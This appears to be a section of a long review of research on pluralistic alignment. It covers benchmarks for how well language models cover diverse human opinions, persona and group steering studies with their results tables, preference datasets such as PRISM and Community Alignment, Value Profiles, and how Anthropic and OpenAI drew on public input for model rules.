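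In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) collected 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website where users build structured lists of arguments for and against a claim. The opinions were almost evenly split between the two sides. Because Kialo's entries are terse, the researchers had GPT-4o expand each one into five longer arguments in the style of Reddit comments, producing 3,810 texts of about 100 words each. Human raters scored a sample of 100 texts at 4.92 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original opinions.

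PERSPECTRA tests whether a model can count the distinct opinions in a passage, match an argument to the opinion behind it, and tell which way a mixed passage leans. It doesn't measure the coverage of the model's own answers. Models often counted too many opinions and misread passages that concede a point before rejecting it. This matters for the automated judges, which have to do much the same work. A judge that mistakes two phrasings of one opinion for two opinions will miscount the viewpoints an answer covers.

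Every entry in the collection is for or against something, which leaves little room for people who think the answer depends on the case or the question is badly put. The collection also doesn't record how many people hold each opinion, so an argument that one person added to Kialo counts as much as a widely held one.

In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, the open database connected with Wikipedia. None of the four models they tested reliably mentioned that a claim was disputed, and letting the models reason first did more harm than good. The set can include only disputes that Wikidata's editors have recorded.

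### Open-ended writing

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, August 2026) compares whole texts, because a story or a list of ideas may contain no stance to extract. A program turns each text into a point in space so that similar texts lie close together. A human text counts as covered if at least one of the model's texts lies within a set distance of it. The in-boundary rate, the counterpart to validity, is the share of the model's texts that lie within the same distance of at least one human text.

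One of their tasks asks for unusual uses of an object. Suppose four people each suggest one use for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model covers three of the four human ideas, and two of its three ideas are in bounds.

Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on this task, on listing words with unrelated meanings, and on Harry Potter fan fiction. They ran each model at a low and a high temperature. They also measured how well a second sample of people covered the first, to see what score was reasonable to expect.

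| Task | Measure | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Second sample of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | Coverage | 0.208 | 0.495 | 0.889 |
| | In bounds | 0.971 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Unrelated words | Coverage | 0.220 | 0.552 | 0.894 |
| | In bounds | 0.985 | 0.969 | 0.930 |
| Fan fiction | Coverage | 0.399 | 0.534 | 0.885 |
| | In bounds | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.899 |

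Raising the temperature improved coverage on every task but, as expected, slightly lowered the in-boundary rate. The small loss suggests that the models had plenty of room to vary more at these settings. The size of the gap between models and humans depends on the chosen distance. On the first task, the models' coverage was 20% of the human sample's with a strict distance and 60% with a loose one, but it stayed below the human level throughout.

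The second sample of people is a useful addition. Even other people cover only about 89% of what people write, so 1.0 is the wrong target here. OvertonBench has no such sample, so no comparable figure exists for how many of its groups would feel represented by an answer written by a thoughtful person.

This method can also show what the models missed, at least for fiction. Yang and colleagues found that the passages one model missed were more likely to have fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books, while the ones it reached tended to have familiar characters, settings and dialogue.

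But being close to a human text is a weaker standard than having someone's support. Two stories can be close because they share a setting, even if they take opposite attitudes to it, and the method would treat one as covering the other. The method also penalizes originality. A rope can serve as a lash, but the model's idea is excluded only because none of the four people thought of it.

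## From group labels to individual preferences

In steerable pluralism, a model faithfully reflects whichever perspective the user names, so different people get different answers rather than one answer that covers many viewpoints. The simplest way to steer a model is to put a label in the prompt, such as "answer as a Japanese woman". This needs no training and no data about anybody, but the answer depends on what the model happened to learn about Japanese women and is the same for every Japanese woman. From 2024, researchers also collected judgments from thousands of individuals and tried to predict what each person would choose.

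### Checking that a label works

Most models change some of their answers when a prompt names a group. The change alone proves nothing, because the new answer may be even less like the group's than the old one. The test of faithful steering therefore compares the model with real members of the group twice:

gain = distance to the group before the label − distance to the group after it

If adding the label reduces the distance from 0.40 to 0.25, the gain is 0.15. If it increases the distance from 0.40 to 0.50, the gain is −0.10, and the model represents the group worse than it did without the label.

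A model can fail this test even when it moves in the right direction. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested started 30 percentage points below real Russians on whether sex between unmarried adults is unacceptable. When asked how a Russian would answer, it ended 43 points above them. That was 13 points further away than it started, so its gain was −13 points.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) ran the test on four models. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, work, family and politics in many countries, and compared the models with respondents in 13 countries. Each cell in the table shows how far the model's answers moved from its default answers in English, followed by the gain.

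| Model | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166, gain 0.007 | 0.193, gain 0.031 | 0.261, gain 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150, gain 0.018 | 0.192, gain 0.019 | 0.209, gain 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168, gain 0.038 | 0.216, gain 0.059 | 0.238, gain 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169, gain −0.007 | 0.216, gain 0.020 | 0.255, gain 0.034 |

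The gains are small compared with the movement, partly because of how the researchers scored the answers. They compared a single answer per question with a whole country's distribution. If 60% of a country says yes, a model that answers no is 0.6 away, and a model that answers yes is still 0.4 away. Switching from no to yes therefore counts as a movement of 1 but a gain of only 0.2.

However, the scoring cannot explain losses. Qwen's gains were negative when it predicted the answers of people in Britain, Canada and the United States. About 40% of its answers for these countries got worse and only a quarter improved, and it was repeatedly wrong on trust, corruption and democracy. Gains were larger for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and on religious questions. GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on religion and science, compared with 0.073 overall, but it failed to predict the Chinese respondents'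 unusually high trust in institutions. A label seems to help most where a country's differences are well known.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference for most models. GPT-5.4's gain was more than twice as large when it predicted a person's answer as when it answered as that person. A low gain for "I am from Egypt" isn't necessarily a failure, though, since a user who mentions a country hasn't asked for that country's average opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should adjust its answer in that case.

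Post-training may also make a model harder to steer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that several training methods reduced a model's ability to adopt other perspectives when used to train it towards a single viewpoint.

### Smaller groups, same difficulty

A country is a coarse label, so an obvious improvement is to name a smaller group. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped the World Values Survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, or by pairs of these, which gave 98 groups. They prompted the model to be a typical Singaporean who was, for example, Chinese and Buddhist. The task was to give that group's most common answer to each of 214 questions.

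Tan and colleagues trained seven small open models on the answers of 50 groups, including some defined by pairs of traits such as sex and religion. They then tested the models on 48 other groups, defined by pairs the models had not seen, such as ethnicity and religion. Training raised the models' average accuracy on the test groups from 45.0% to 62.4%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4.1. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to put together a persona from its parts.

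A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned Singapore's usual answer to each question and ignored the label. This could have made it more accurate because the same questions appeared in training and testing, and every group had the same most common answer on 49 of the 214. Showing that the label worked requires comparing the same model's accuracy with and without it, since neither changing an answer nor matching a group's answer is enough evidence.

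Before training, the models were better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans than older people or the Malay and Indian minorities. Training helped every group defined by age and ethnicity, but not equally. Accuracy for Chinese respondents aged 25 to 34 rose from 48.5% to 67.7%, and for Malay respondents aged 55 to 64 from 39.7% to 55.2%.

Tan and colleagues report that training made accuracy more equal across groups but the size of errors less equal. Both results depend on their measure of inequality, which divides the gap between the best and worst groups by the larger of the two figures. Without that division, both trends reverse for the groups defined by age and ethnicity. The accuracy gap grew from 10.8 to 12.5 percentage points, while the gap in average error shrank from 0.081 to 0.070.

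A model that scored perfectly on this test would still leave out everyone who disagrees with the most common view in their group. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this may silence minorities within groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) notes that its own method also discards disagreement within the group. It adds that a score for matching a group's opinions does not show what else changed in the model.

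### PRISM: ratings from known people

Dividing people into smaller groups soon leaves too few respondents in each, and the members still differ from one another. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) instead records each person's own judgments. Its participants were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly matched the census. The data were collected in November and December 2023.

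1. Participants filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. They also described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave.
2. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country.
3. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, in about 50 words each. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the program stored as a number from 1 to 100.
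4. The participant continued the conversation with the highest-rated model, then explained what was good or bad about it.

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated answers, each linked to the rater's survey. Its main contribution was to let researchers study how ratings differ between people. Most of OvertonBench's questions later came from these conversations.

Participants' survey responses about what they wanted from a chatbot in general were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for preferring a particular answer, although the choice of topic and models may have obscured the connection. Participants also disagreed widely about how important it was for a chatbot to reflect their values. They rated this at 54 out of 100 on average, compared with averages of 86 to 89 for factual, fluent and helpful answers.

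The ranking of models depended on whose ratings were counted. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in conversations with no set theme, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

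Some of these changes may be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues could barely separate the top ten models using random samples of 100 participants, so a small regional group could produce a different ranking even if its members had the same tastes as everyone else. Participants also chose their own topics, so two groups may have rated the models on different questions. The researchers reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation but could not remove it.

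They then simulated groups choosing one model for everybody. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average, and they measured how much other people liked that model. Small groups more often picked a model that the population rated poorly. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to pick better models for the US population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse ones for people who were not white, a loss that an average over the whole population would have hidden.

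The model that most often came first for Americans had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others, compared with 25% if participants had picked at random. Even with careful sampling, using a single ranking to choose a model for everyone would still leave most people without their first choice.

### Why similar answers hide preferences

People can only show a preference between the answers in front of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious annotator will choose the kindest or best written of them. The dataset then records a preference for kindness or good writing, and no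 training method can recover the preference for a religious reply.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers compared people with models on 60 everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. The survey firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of the requests and chose one of four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3. The researchers had prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one balancing them.

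Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One contrasts reason and social change with religion and tradition, and the other contrasts personal autonomy ("self-expression") with economic and physical security ("survival"). Twenty-one models then answered the same requests freely, and GPT-4o judged which values their answers expressed.

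People in every country were spread in all directions around the balanced position, but in English, all 21 models were almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture, meaning different systems behave alike. They calculate that the models' answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

That figure probably overstates how precisely the mismatch was measured, and perhaps how large it is. Each person's position on a dimension depends on about seven choices, assuming the requests were split evenly. Someone who chose at random would typically land about 0.15 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, so part of the spread between people could be noise. The main analysis also left out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, which removes some of the people who were happy with a model's default answer. But these problems do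 not explain why all the models leaned the same way.

This uniformity affects the usual way of collecting preferences, in which a program draws several answers independently, from one model or from several. On average, a set of four answers from one model had a 15% chance of including one with traditional values and a 30% chance of including one that emphasized survival. If every request were alike, 15% would mean that about 4% of single answers were traditional:

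1 − (1 − 0.04)⁴ ≈ 0.15

At that rate, it would take about 23 independent draws to have a 60% chance of including a traditional answer, far more than most people would want to read. Raising the temperature did not reliably produce more varied values.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together and told it to make them "represent diverse values". The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so a secular first answer makes another secular one less likely. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised the chance that the four answers included a traditional one from 15% to 60%, and a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%, although the instruction did not mention those values.

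Researchers tested whether more varied answers helped by training models on three versions of PRISM. The first used independent answers from one Llama model, the second used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated answers from one model. GPT-4o, standing in for a human annotator, chose the answers that best fitted a given value. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two versions expressed that value better than they had before fine-tuning only slightly more often than chance. Models fine-tuned on the third version did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

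Asking one model for varied answers was therefore more useful than using 21 models. But GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, and its judgments of what is "traditional" may differ from those of traditional people. Zhang and colleagues reply that GPT-4o scored all three versions, so its errors do not explain the difference between them. This is a good defence of the comparison, but although the experiment shows that models can learn a value from varied answers, it does not show that they learned what any real person wanted.

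The researchers used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices from the same five countries. Annotators chose among four answers to each opening message. A model wrote three of the answers together so that they would differ from one another, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama answer.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they came from | Born in 75 countries | Five countries |
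| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Conversations per person (median) | 6 | 26 |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | On the whole conversation | On the choice itself, for 44% of comparisons |

With ten or more people choosing between the same answers, researchers can measure disagreement without confusing it with a difference in topic. The 26 conversations per person also let them use some of a person's choices to predict the others. However, Community Alignment covers far fewer countries than PRISM, and its annotators still choose among answers that a model generated to represent diverse values. If the model doesn't generate the answer someone would have wanted, the dataset can't capture that preference.

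### Value Profiles

A system has to turn a person's past choices into something it can use. The simplest method is to put the raw ratings in the prompt, but a long list of ratings doesn't show the person how the system represents them. Sorensen, who led the 2024 roadmap, worked on an alternative with researchers at Google DeepMind. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used two language models.

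1. An encoder reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short text about the values that might explain them. The best encoder was Gemini 1.5 Pro.
2. A decoder, based on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, reads this value profile and a new question or comment, and predicts how the person will rate it.
3. Training adjusts only the decoder. If both models trained together, they might develop wording that helped prediction but meant little to people.

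In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine. The decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94% when the profile put the collective good first.

The researchers measured how much a profile reduced the decoder's cross-entropy loss on ratings by people who were absent from training. This is the test of faithful steering applied to individuals, since it subtracts the error with information about the person from the error without it. The numbers in this example are invented:

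| Information about the person | Probability given to their actual rating | Loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.69 | |
| Demographics | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Value profile | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Past ratings | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Here the profile keeps about 73% of the useful information in the past ratings. In the real tests, Gemini's profiles kept over 70% on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, the safety of chatbot conversations and moral judgments. Raw ratings generally predicted best, followed by profiles and then demographics. On most datasets, even a full list of demographics hardly improved predictions compared with knowing nothing about the person.

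The exception was OpinionQA, the collection of American polls, where demographics did better than profiles. The demographics included political affiliation, which strongly predicts how someone will answer a political poll. Profiles and demographics together usually did better than either alone, so the two contain partly different information.

The comparison is somewhat unequal, because a profile comes from ratings on the same kind of task, while demographics do not. It shows that a person's past judgments predict new ones better than their age or ethnicity does, as Jury Learning had also found, but not that values matter more than background in general. The encoder also has no input for a new user who has rated nothing.

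Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by finding a few profiles that together predicted everyone's ratings well. On the chatbot safety ratings, two profiles kept 60% of the useful information. One described people who were highly tolerant of offensive language, and the other described people who were sensitive to possible harm. These groups cut across age, gender and ethnicity, so grouping people by demographics would have missed them. On OpinionQA, by contrast, one group consisted mostly of self-described liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives, although the encoder had not seen anyone's politics.

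A profile in plain language lets people see and correct what the system has inferred about them. In one test, Gemini matched pairs of profiles to the predictions they had led to with 80% to 96% accuracy, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. But the profiles in each pair had led to very different predictions, and Gemini had also generated the profiles. Nobody asked the people described whether their profiles were accurate.

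Several explanations can fit the same ratings. A person who rarely marks comments as toxic may care about free speech, be hard to offend, or not be paying attention. The encoder has to infer which explanation applies, so a profile that predicts well can still misdescribe someone's values. It may also reveal beliefs that they would rather keep private. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own. This would give people more control, but the profiles might predict less well, since PRISM participants' stated preferences only weakly matched their reasons for choosing answers.

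### PERSONA and its invented people

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated people, so researchers can test a new chatbot without recruiting real people again and getting a group that never quite matches the last one. Castricato, Lile and colleagues started from US census records, added personality traits, values and quirks, and had GPT-4 fill in the remaining details and remove contradictory combinations. This produced 1,586 personas that any researcher can use at any time.

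They also selected 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 classified as controversial. For each pairing of a persona and a question, GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer and then revised it to suit the persona. They assumed that the persona would prefer the revision. The dataset contains 317,200 pairs of answers, which is more than the number of comparisons in Community Alignment, but none of the preferences came from the person they describe.

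When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the two answers, it picked the revised one 96% of the time. This shows little beyond GPT-4's consistency with itself, since it also wrote both answers and much of each persona.

The researchers also asked 80 human participants to imitate 20 of the personas, with four people for each. The participants' choices agreed well with GPT-4's, with scores mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the participants were playing a role, just as GPT-4 was. If both share a stereotype of a retired farmer from Iowa, for example, they will agree about what he would choose, even if real retired farmers would choose something else. A better check would be to recruit people who match the personas and ask for their own preferences.

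PERSONA is more useful for testing whether a model can follow a detailed description. When models were given no information about the persona, a language model judge rated only about 5% of their answers as suitably personalised. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the description relevant to the question. Developers can repeat this test exactly after every change to a model, which they cannot do with PRISM's participants. But Castricato and colleagues warn that the role-playing may be less reliable for marginalised groups, whose preferences developers most need to check against real people.

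Many researchers have used artificial personas without saying clearly whom the personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used them and found that 43% aimed to represent an undifferentiated "general population". Only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

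## What frontier developers took up and what they left

Several of the studies so far came from frontier developers. Anthropic staff built GlobalOpinionQA, Google DeepMind researchers worked on *Value Profiles*, and Meta produced Community Alignment. This says little about the chatbots that these companies sell, since research teams often publish ideas that product teams never use. It helps to separate four degrees of uptake:

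1. The company's staff publish research on pluralism.
2. The company publishes a rule that asks its models for pluralistic behaviour.
3. The company tests whether the models it releases behave that way.
4. The company shows that it trains those models to behave that way.

Evidence for one degree of adoption doesn't establish the next. A company can publish a rule that its models regularly break, and a model can pass a test because of training done for another purpose.

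In much of their own work, the companies ask members of the public what a model should write or which rules it should follow. This work began in 2022, before the roadmap introduced the field's terms.

### Statements a whole group can accept

The DeepMind system from which the roadmap took its welfare functions was an early project of this kind. It drafts statements that a small group might agree on. Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in Britain for it, in 746 groups, at a cost of about £46,000. They trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to write the drafts. A reward model usually gives an answer one score for everybody, but theirs also took in a person's written opinion, so the score could differ between group members.

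About half of the questions divided the group that discussed them. On 41% of these divisive questions, at least one of the system's statements got at least mild agreement from every member.

To check that the statements depended on the people in the group, the researchers secretly withheld the opinions of one or two members from the model. On a seven-point scale, those members agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less than the members whose opinions were included. They thought it was about as well written, so the model was doing more than writing prose that anyone would like.

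One of the paper's examples, chosen at random from the divisive questions, shows how people's views can be lost in reaching agreement. Three people considered whether to lower speed limits. One thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The third was mostly content with things as they were. The system generated a statement describing the current limits as appropriate and calling for stricter enforcement and more public education about the effects of speeding.

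Two of the three people had asked for some limits to be lowered, but the statement doesn't mention this. It keeps the second person's reasons as a topic for education but leaves out the conclusion those reasons supported. All three might still accept the statement, since none of them opposed enforcement.

Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could misrepresent the minority by presenting a consensus statement as unanimous. They offer their system as a tool for groups that want to find common ground and can accept losing some detail. Unlike a committee, which has to issue one statement, a chatbot answering a stranger's question about speed limits can report that people disagree.

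### A constitution from the public

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a written principle, and these choices replace many of the human comparisons in RLHF. Whoever writes the principles therefore has a great deal of influence. Anthropic's own staff wrote them for Claude, the company's chatbot. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative set. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the process.

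1. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and added their own. They used Polis, the consultation platform whose method OvertonBench later adapted. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically infeasible, which left 275.
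3. Polis found two groups of voters with different opinions. The researchers kept the statements that passed a threshold of agreement in both groups.
4. They merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form that Constitutional AI uses, "Choose the response that is more X".
5. They trained one small model on the public constitution and another on the 58 principles that Anthropic had written, with everything else the same.

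About half of the concepts and values in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

The two models did equally well on math and language tests, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less stereotyping in all nine social categories of a standard test, especially for disability and physical appearance.

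Anthropic also tested both models on OpinionQA, the collection of American poll questions. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, and the public-constitution model's answers were generally less like people's answers than those of the model trained on the staff's principles. This is unsurprising, because the participants wrote rules of conduct for a chatbot and were not asked for their views on guns or abortion. But it shows that public input into the rules does not guarantee distributional pluralism in the answers.

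The experiment has weaknesses, most of which Anthropic reports. The researchers used two screening questions to admit only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because others had submitted off-topic statements in a pilot. The sample therefore consists of Americans interested in AI, whatever its balance of age, income and region. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts, which they say was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them. A principle about disabled users, for example, can have little effect if it doesn't apply to any training prompt. This may partly explain why the models differed so little.

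*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) later presented the work as an academic paper. Esin Durmus, a co-author, had led the GlobalOpinionQA study and ran the OpinionQA test for this experiment. At the time of the experiment, Claude still used the constitution that Anthropic's staff had put together.

### What a filter for agreement removes

Step 3 required both groups to agree, which protects a minority better than a simple majority vote. Suppose the groups have 600 and 400 members, and a statement needs 60% support in each. The percentages below are invented, but participants did submit similar statements, and the researchers dropped the last two because the groups disagreed.

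| Statement | Group of 600 | Group of 400 | Everyone | By majority vote | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give balanced information that reflects all sides | 90% | 85% | 88% | Adopted | Adopted |
| Put the common good above individual rights | 80% | 30% | 60% | Adopted | Dropped |
| Put individual liberty above collective welfare | 15% | 75% | 39% | Rejected | Dropped |

A majority vote would have imposed the larger group's view on the smaller. The filter imposes neither view, but it leaves the constitution without guidance on the matter. When users ask whether the government should make vaccination compulsory, the model's answer will depend on its pretraining and on how the remaining principles happen to apply, and no participant voted on either.

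A pluralist could use the votes that the filter discards. Both positions have enough support to belong in the Overton window, so a model could present both. It could argue from either one when a user asks, or favour each about as often as people do.

The first row complicates this contrast because the real public constitution includes a very similar principle. Under it, the model should choose the response that gives balanced, objective information reflecting all sides of a situation, which is close to requiring Overton pluralism. Both groups of voters supported this principle, so people who disagree about liberty and the common good can still agree on how a chatbot should handle their disagreement.

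Seeking agreement on answers removes disagreement from what users read, as in the statement on speed limits. Disagreement can survive a search for agreed rules, provided that one of the rules protects it. This is a good defence of the constitutional approach, but it doesn't show that such a rule works. None of the tests that Anthropic reported measured how many sides the trained model presented.

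### OpenAI's thousand reviewers

OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, alongside its grants for outside experiments in "democratic inputs" to AI. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a pilot that June in which the American public helped draw up a ranked list of the risks that worried them most. The organisers meant the list to inform model testing and release criteria. The list is another pooled result, which records the order of people's concerns but not who holds them.

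A larger survey in 2025 addressed the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the survey had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. They didn't read the Spec. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people's values might differ, and explained each ranking.

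The design has much in common with research on pluralism. Three of the four responses to each prompt were meant to cover different realistic opinions about how best to answer it, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from GPT-4o. The annotators for Meta's Community Alignment chose from nearly the same mix. The visible link to the earlier research is Mitchell Gordon, one of the project's four core contributors, who had led the work on juries of annotators and helped write the roadmap. The post doesn't cite the roadmap or use its terms.

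OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with its own rules by having GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same responses according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

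The 80% figure is hard to interpret because two quite different situations could produce it. OpenAI's list of limitations refers to pairwise preferences, which suggests that the figure counts pairs of responses. If so, guessing would score 50%.

| | Do participants agree with each other? | What does the ranker get wrong? | Could a better Spec raise the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Always | One pair in five, for everybody | Yes, to 100% |
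| Case 2 | On every pair, 80% prefer one response and 20% the other | Nothing, if the aim is to match the majority | No |

In the second case, the Spec already does as well as any single set of rules could, but a fifth of people still disagree with its choice on every pair, so revising it wouldn't close the remaining gap. The real survey presumably contained some of both cases. The average doesn't show how much of each, but other researchers can separate them using the data OpenAI released.

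OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the responses, had already been trained on human preference data, and that this probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much it contributes.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements between people and the ranker into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes and kept those that reduced the disagreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed. But reading everything by hand becomes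 impractical as the number of participants grows.

OpenAI staff decided what to adopt by weighing the proposals against safety policy, planned products and risks that rankings of single responses cannot reveal, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. The company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest, and it did not check with the participants that its proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for September 2025 credit the survey with improvements to two parts of the Spec, one on safety limits and one on truthfulness.

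OpenAI says the project worked on preferences that participants shared. It describes disagreement among participants as important and says that no single default will satisfy everyone in such cases, but it leaves the subject, which was the main question for pluralism, to future research. OpenAI collected individual rankings, with reasons, from people in 19 countries and used them to improve one set of rules for everybody.

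### Rules for contested questions

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec divides its instructions by how easily someone can override them. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, most of which concern serious harm. Everything else is a default, meaning the model's best guess about what people want when they haven't said. Hints in the conversation can change the defaults for tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can change those for truthfulness and objectivity.

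Two defaults in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec concern contested questions: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The blogger thezvi lists both among its rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

The objectivity rule comes closest to Overton pluralism. A model that answers a moral question objectively will often have to describe several positions, because adopting any one of them would mean taking a side. But an answer can be objective without covering the range of views people hold. Asked whether schools should ban smartphones, a chatbot could objectively report only the research on test scores and sleep, without representing any of the three groups in the earlier poll.

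The rule on perspectives resembles steerable pluralism. Under it, a model should make the case for or against a smartphone ban, whichever the user asks for. But the rule covers only whether a model will present a view, while the roadmap's definition requires the model to reflect that view faithfully.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that a response should suit the person's language, culture and preferences. Objectivity remained one of the firmer standards. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one merely from a guess about what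 they would like to hear.

Under this rule, if a woman mentions that she is Catholic and later asks what to think about assisted dying, her remark alone is no reason to give her the Catholic position as the answer. If she asks for the Church's view, the model should explain it. The model may use what it remembers about her in other ways. In OpenAI's example, it helps someone compare job offers and considers their earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

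OpenAI's rule takes a position on a question that Wedgwood and colleagues had left open, whether a model should adjust its answer for a user who says "I am from Egypt". It also addresses a fault found in the study of Reddit threads, where models covered fewer viewpoints once a prompt had revealed what the user believed. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the research on individual preferences. Systems such as Value Profiles use a person's past choices to predict how they will judge a new case. Using such a profile to choose the political slant of an answer, without being asked, looks very much like what OpenAI tells its models to avoid.

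The rules also set out who can steer the models. Developers who build on OpenAI's models direct them within OpenAI's limits, and users direct them within the developer's. A campaign group could build a chatbot that argues its side, and visitors to its website would get that perspective without having chosen it. OpenAI has committed never to use hidden instructions in its own product, ChatGPT, to compromise objectivity on purpose. The roadmap's definition of steerable pluralism doesn't specify who gives the instruction, which matters a good deal when one company sells the model to another.

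The Spec also limits when a chatbot should bring up competing values. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The Spec requires the chatbot to provide the plan without first raising ethical questions about the business, because raising them would treat the user as needing to justify a legal request. Given the same situation, Kaleido would generate considerations for and against. Under the Spec, a list like that is appropriate when a user asks whether to start the company.

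In a later post, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi finds the October version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. thezvi mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model or a reader how to handle hard cases. That is a serious weakness on contested questions, because "be objective" is difficult to apply to a question such as whether a war is just, even though it is easy to accept in general.

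### What the tests measure

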